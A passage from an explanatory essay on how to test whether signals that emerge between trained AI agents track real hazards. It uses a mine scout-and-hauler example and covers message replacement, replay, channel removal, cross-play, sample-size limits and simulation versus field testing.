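The messages predicted their sender's actions just as well when the partner never received them, so their usefulness to the partner can't explain the link. Lowe and colleagues traced it to the design of the networks, in which an agent's messages and actions came from the same internal layers. Learning to act well had made those layers group inputs by the best action, so even an untrained message output tended to produce different symbols for different actions. When they gave each agent separate networks for messages and actions, most of the effect disappeared.

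The partners had little reason to use the message, since they could already get most of its information from the payoff table. Changing the message had almost no effect on the partner's choice in 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest.

The same could happen in the mine if the scout had to steer around gas itself. Its network would learn to tell gas from clear air, and its letters might differ between the two even if the hauler never used them. Such a label would track gas, and an inspector could learn something from the log, but the label wouldn't protect the hauler.

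Agents can also respond to a signal that doesn't track a hazard, as the robots did when they kept approaching a misleading blue light. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand", and a hauler that paused at every letter but then entered anyway would meet it.

A tester who looks only at records of letters and actions can also miss real listening. Suppose half the haulers avoid gas and enter only when they hear B, while the other half collect gas samples and enter only when they hear A. The average entry rate is then 50% after either letter, so the letters seem to have no effect. Lowe and colleagues criticise an earlier measure, instantaneous coordination, for this reason. The tester has to compare how the same hauler responds to A and B in the same situation.

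### Replacing and replaying messages

Lowe and colleagues propose testing a message's effect by intervention. To calculate their measure, the causal influence of communication, a tester substitutes each possible message in turn, keeps everything else the receiver sees the same, and records how the probabilities of the receiver's actions change. In the tunnel, the tester stops the hauler at an entrance, sends A, records what it does, and then repeats the trial with B. Researchers used the same idea in the vervet playbacks when they played a call with no predator present.

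The result applies only to the situations tested. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) replaces symbols while holding the receiver's state and task fixed. It states that this identifies a local effect in the designed game and doesn't show that the symbol has a meaning people could interpret. The paper also requires checking that the agents have no other channel. If the hauler can see the scout backing out of a tunnel, the hauler may stay out whatever letter arrives, and the tester could wrongly conclude that it ignores warnings.

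Replacing a message with an arbitrary one may give the receiver a message it would never normally get. Replaying a real message from another occasion avoids this. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, do this with agents that receive an echo of their own messages. They replace the echo with a symbol the same agent sent in a different episode, which keeps the usual symbol frequencies but breaks the link with the present situation.

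Zhang and Emu applied replay to language models that pass internal vectors to each other. They compared the receiver's accuracy when it got no message, a message about a different problem, and the message about the current problem. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

| Model and problems | Adding a message about another problem | Switching to the right message | Total effect |
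|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, arithmetic | −6.2 | +5.2 | −1.0 |
| 8B, arithmetic | +4.0 | −2.3 | +1.7 |
| 4B, competition mathematics | +8.3 | +6.7 | +15.0 |
| 8B, competition mathematics | +8.1 | +1.9 | +10.0 |

In the first row, communication had almost no total effect because receiving any message hurt the smaller model, while the content of the right message made up for most of that loss. In the last row, most of the benefit appeared even when the messages were about the wrong problem. The samples contained only 40 to 100 problems, so some of the smaller figures may be due to chance. Still, the pattern suggests that a channel's total effect is a poor way to judge it. For example, a hauler might have fewer accidents with a scout simply because any incoming letter makes it slow down.

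Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write a message to itself using the same amount of computation. On the arithmetic problems, the smaller model did about as well with its own message as with the sender's, so a message's content can be useful even when it doesn't come from a second agent. A hauler with its own good gas sensor might gain nothing from the scout's labels, even if they were accurate.

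The tester can also change the facts behind the message. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), one agent needs a code from a table that only its partner can see. The experimenters swap an entry in the table, leave the first agent's own information unchanged, and check whether its answer follows the new entry. In the mine, the tester can alter the gas reading that reaches the scout while the hauler waits at the same entrance. If the hauler's behaviour follows the altered reading, the chain from reading to letter to action works. The meter needs a separate test to check that its readings follow the gas.

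### Removing the channel

Switching off the messages seems the most direct way to test whether they matter, though the result can mislead. Nunley learned a good deal by cutting his agents' two sources of sound. But Lowe and colleagues point out that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so a network that has always received a message may fail when the message is set to zero, even if the messages contained no useful information.

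The result also depends on what the hauler does when it receives no message. Suppose the scout's code is perfect, a tenth of the tunnels contain gas, G = 1 and L = 20.

| What the hauler receives | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| The right letter | 0.90 |
| A letter from another tunnel, chosen at random | −0.99 |
| Nothing, and it enters by default | −1.10 |
| Nothing, and it stays out by default | 0 |

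Removing the channel lowers the score by 2.00 with one default and by 0.90 with the other, even though the label is the same. Replay, which replaces the right letters with random ones, lowers the score by 1.89 in both cases, so it measures the value of the content more consistently. Like the training reward, though, replay can't show whether the label tracks gas or haze where the two occur together.

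To find out what communication adds, Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with the channel and another without it from the start. A better result with the channel shows that the agents use it, but they may also be using it when the results are equal, because agents without a channel may find another way to coordinate. For example, the hauler might learn to stay out of every tunnel on the east side.

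### Pairing agents from separate training runs

Cross-play means pairing agents that trained separately. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) found that agents trained by one method coordinated well with the partners they trained with, but not with any other agents trained by the same method. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) applied the test to communication by pairing senders and receivers that never influenced each other's training. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023), pairs of agents trained by different methods did particularly badly.

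Failure with new partners is weak evidence that labels don't track hazards because, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) notes, agents trained together often settle on conventions that nobody else shares. Suppose many pairs of scouts and haulers separately learn perfect codes. Half use A for gas and B for safe, and the other half use the reverse. When the tester mixes the pairs, half the new ones share a code and earn 0.90 per tunnel. The other half lose 2.00 per tunnel because the hauler enters only the tunnels with gas. The average is −0.55, even though every scout tracks gas perfectly. Swapping the letters for the mismatched pairs brings the average back to 0.90.

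Success with strangers is also weak evidence of grounding, because signs that look like their meanings are easier to understand. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, trained separate populations of agents that communicated by drawing lines. Strangers understood agents from larger populations better, and those agents' sketches looked more like the pictures they stood for. In *Quantifying the Emergence of Symbolic Communication*, Cheng, Kuo and colleagues had pairs of people communicate only by driving cars on a screen. Partners came to understand 81 per cent of the signs that resembled their meanings, but only 28 per cent of the arbitrary ones. A stranger would therefore easily recognise a sketch of yellow haze, but the sketch would be no better as a gas warning than the letter A.

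Separate training runs are more useful for repeating the other tests. If ten scouts from ten runs all follow haze in the four-way test, the training mine is the likely cause, and training another scout there probably won't help. If only two do, the operator can choose among the other eight.

### New hazards and continued learning

The tester has to decide beforehand which hazards the label should cover. A scout that encountered only gas in training might not warn of flooding, but that wouldn't show that its label is ungrounded, just as ignoring carbon monoxide doesn't make a smoke alarm faulty.

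A test on a new hazard also needs a control. Suppose the scout has never seen a flooded tunnel but warns in 90 per cent of them. It may have learned something general about danger, or it may warn about anything unfamiliar. Testing it on harmless novelties, such as a fresh coat of paint or a parked trolley, can distinguish these explanations. If the scout warns about 88 per cent of those as well, it is probably reacting to novelty. That caution may be useful, but it will fade as floods become familiar unless the scout learns that they are harmful.

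People can extend a code when they need to. The pairs that Cheng and colleagues studied generally introduced new signs when new concepts appeared at the end of the game. A scout with two letters and no further training can't add a sign, so it must either put a new hazard under an existing letter or miss it.

Test results also go out of date if the agents keep learning. In the image experiments by Park and colleagues, one more pass through misleading training data made networks follow texture in most conflicting cases. The tester should repeat the tests after retraining or a change of partner. If language-model agents keep their codes in a record of earlier exchanges, the tester should also repeat the tests after clearing or extending that record. The test tunnels have to stay out of the training data, or the agents may learn the test.

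Frequent retesting produces false alarms. If each retest has a 5 per cent chance of flagging a label that hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 retests is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Repeating any failed test before acting on it keeps the number of false alarms manageable.

### How many hazards to test

Suppose the scout warns correctly in all of 300 trials with gas. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the miss rate is m and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is

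(1 − m)ⁿ

With n = 300, this chance falls to 5 per cent when m is about 0.01. After a clean run of 300, the tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 / n for a clean run, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials.

| Misses in 300 trials with gas | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
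|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

Only trials with gas count towards these limits. If 1 per cent of tunnels hold gas, a tester who relies on natural cases will need about 30,000 tunnels to collect 300 of them. A report that the scout was right in 10,000 tunnels may therefore include only 100 tests of whether it can detect gas.

Repeated trials in the same place provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Suppose the 300 trials are ten releases in each of 30 tunnels, and results within a tunnel have a correlation of 0.21, the figure Hossain and colleagues found for judges' errors. The standard adjustment divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.21, which gives the equivalent of about 104 independent trials. If there are no errors in the 300 trials, the upper limit on the error rate is then about 2.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

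Running more trials doesn't make up for testing the wrong cases. A scout that responds to haze and warns in 99.9 per cent of hazy tunnels has a 74 per cent chance of missing nothing in 300 trials with hazy gas, but it could still miss nearly all colourless gas. The 1 per cent limit applies only to the kinds of gas, concentrations and conditions tested.

Whether a 1 per cent miss rate is good enough depends on the stakes. Suppose 1 per cent of tunnels hold gas, and the scout misses 1 per cent of those and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of clear tunnels. After an all-clear, the odds against gas are about 9,400 to 1, so entering is worthwhile only if the loss from gas is less than about 9,400 times the gain from a clear passage. The risk may be acceptable for a cheap robot but probably isn't for a miner, in which case the operator would need more trials or a second safeguard.

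### Staged hazards, simulation and the field

Because real hazards are rare, most of the 300 cases will have to be staged, and the scout may learn to respond to signs of the staging, such as the sound of the valve or the tester's equipment. Sham releases, in which the tester opens the valve but lets out ordinary air, show whether this has happened. If the tester uses a harmless substitute gas, a scout that responds to the chemistry of the real gas may ignore it and fail a test it should pass. Releasing real gas in a sealed tunnel with nobody inside is a better test, though a more expensive one. The tester should include many concentrations near the harmful limit, because a scout that detects only high concentrations would pass a test that used nothing else.

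Simulation removes the danger and most of the expense. The program holds the true state of every tunnel, so the tester can run all four combinations of gas and haze thousands of times. But simulated gas has only the properties the programmer gave it. If the programmer drew gas as a yellow haze, the tester can find out whether the scout responds to the haze, but not how often real gas is yellow. The simulation also omits any cue the programmer didn't know about, such as a change in the echo of the scout's motors.

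Sensor recordings from real tunnels, paired with meter readings, can bring the test closer to real conditions. The tester plays the recordings to the scout and compares its letters with the readings. The tester can then check the simulation's predictions with a modest number of physical trials. If the simulation predicts a warning rate of 96 per cent, but 40 releases in a real tunnel produce only 30 warnings, chance can't plausibly explain the difference, and the simulated results provide little evidence about that mine.

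Little published evidence comes from field tests. In their 2024 review, Boldt and Mortensen judged that the advantages of emergent communication had "yet to be shown in a real-world task". The work they describe on communication between agents is largely navigation tasks and signalling games, and they regard most of it as small-scale proof of concept. They present self-driving cars as a possible application, illustrated with scenes from a driving simulator. They describe no field test of such communication on a road, in a mine or at a rescue site, and so none that measured a physical hazard independently of the agents. In the experiments by Floreano and by Nunley, the poison and the predator were simulated. Isbell and Bidner came closer to the kind of measurement needed, but in a study of monkeys, where GPS collars recorded the leopards' locations whether or not any vervet gave the alarm.
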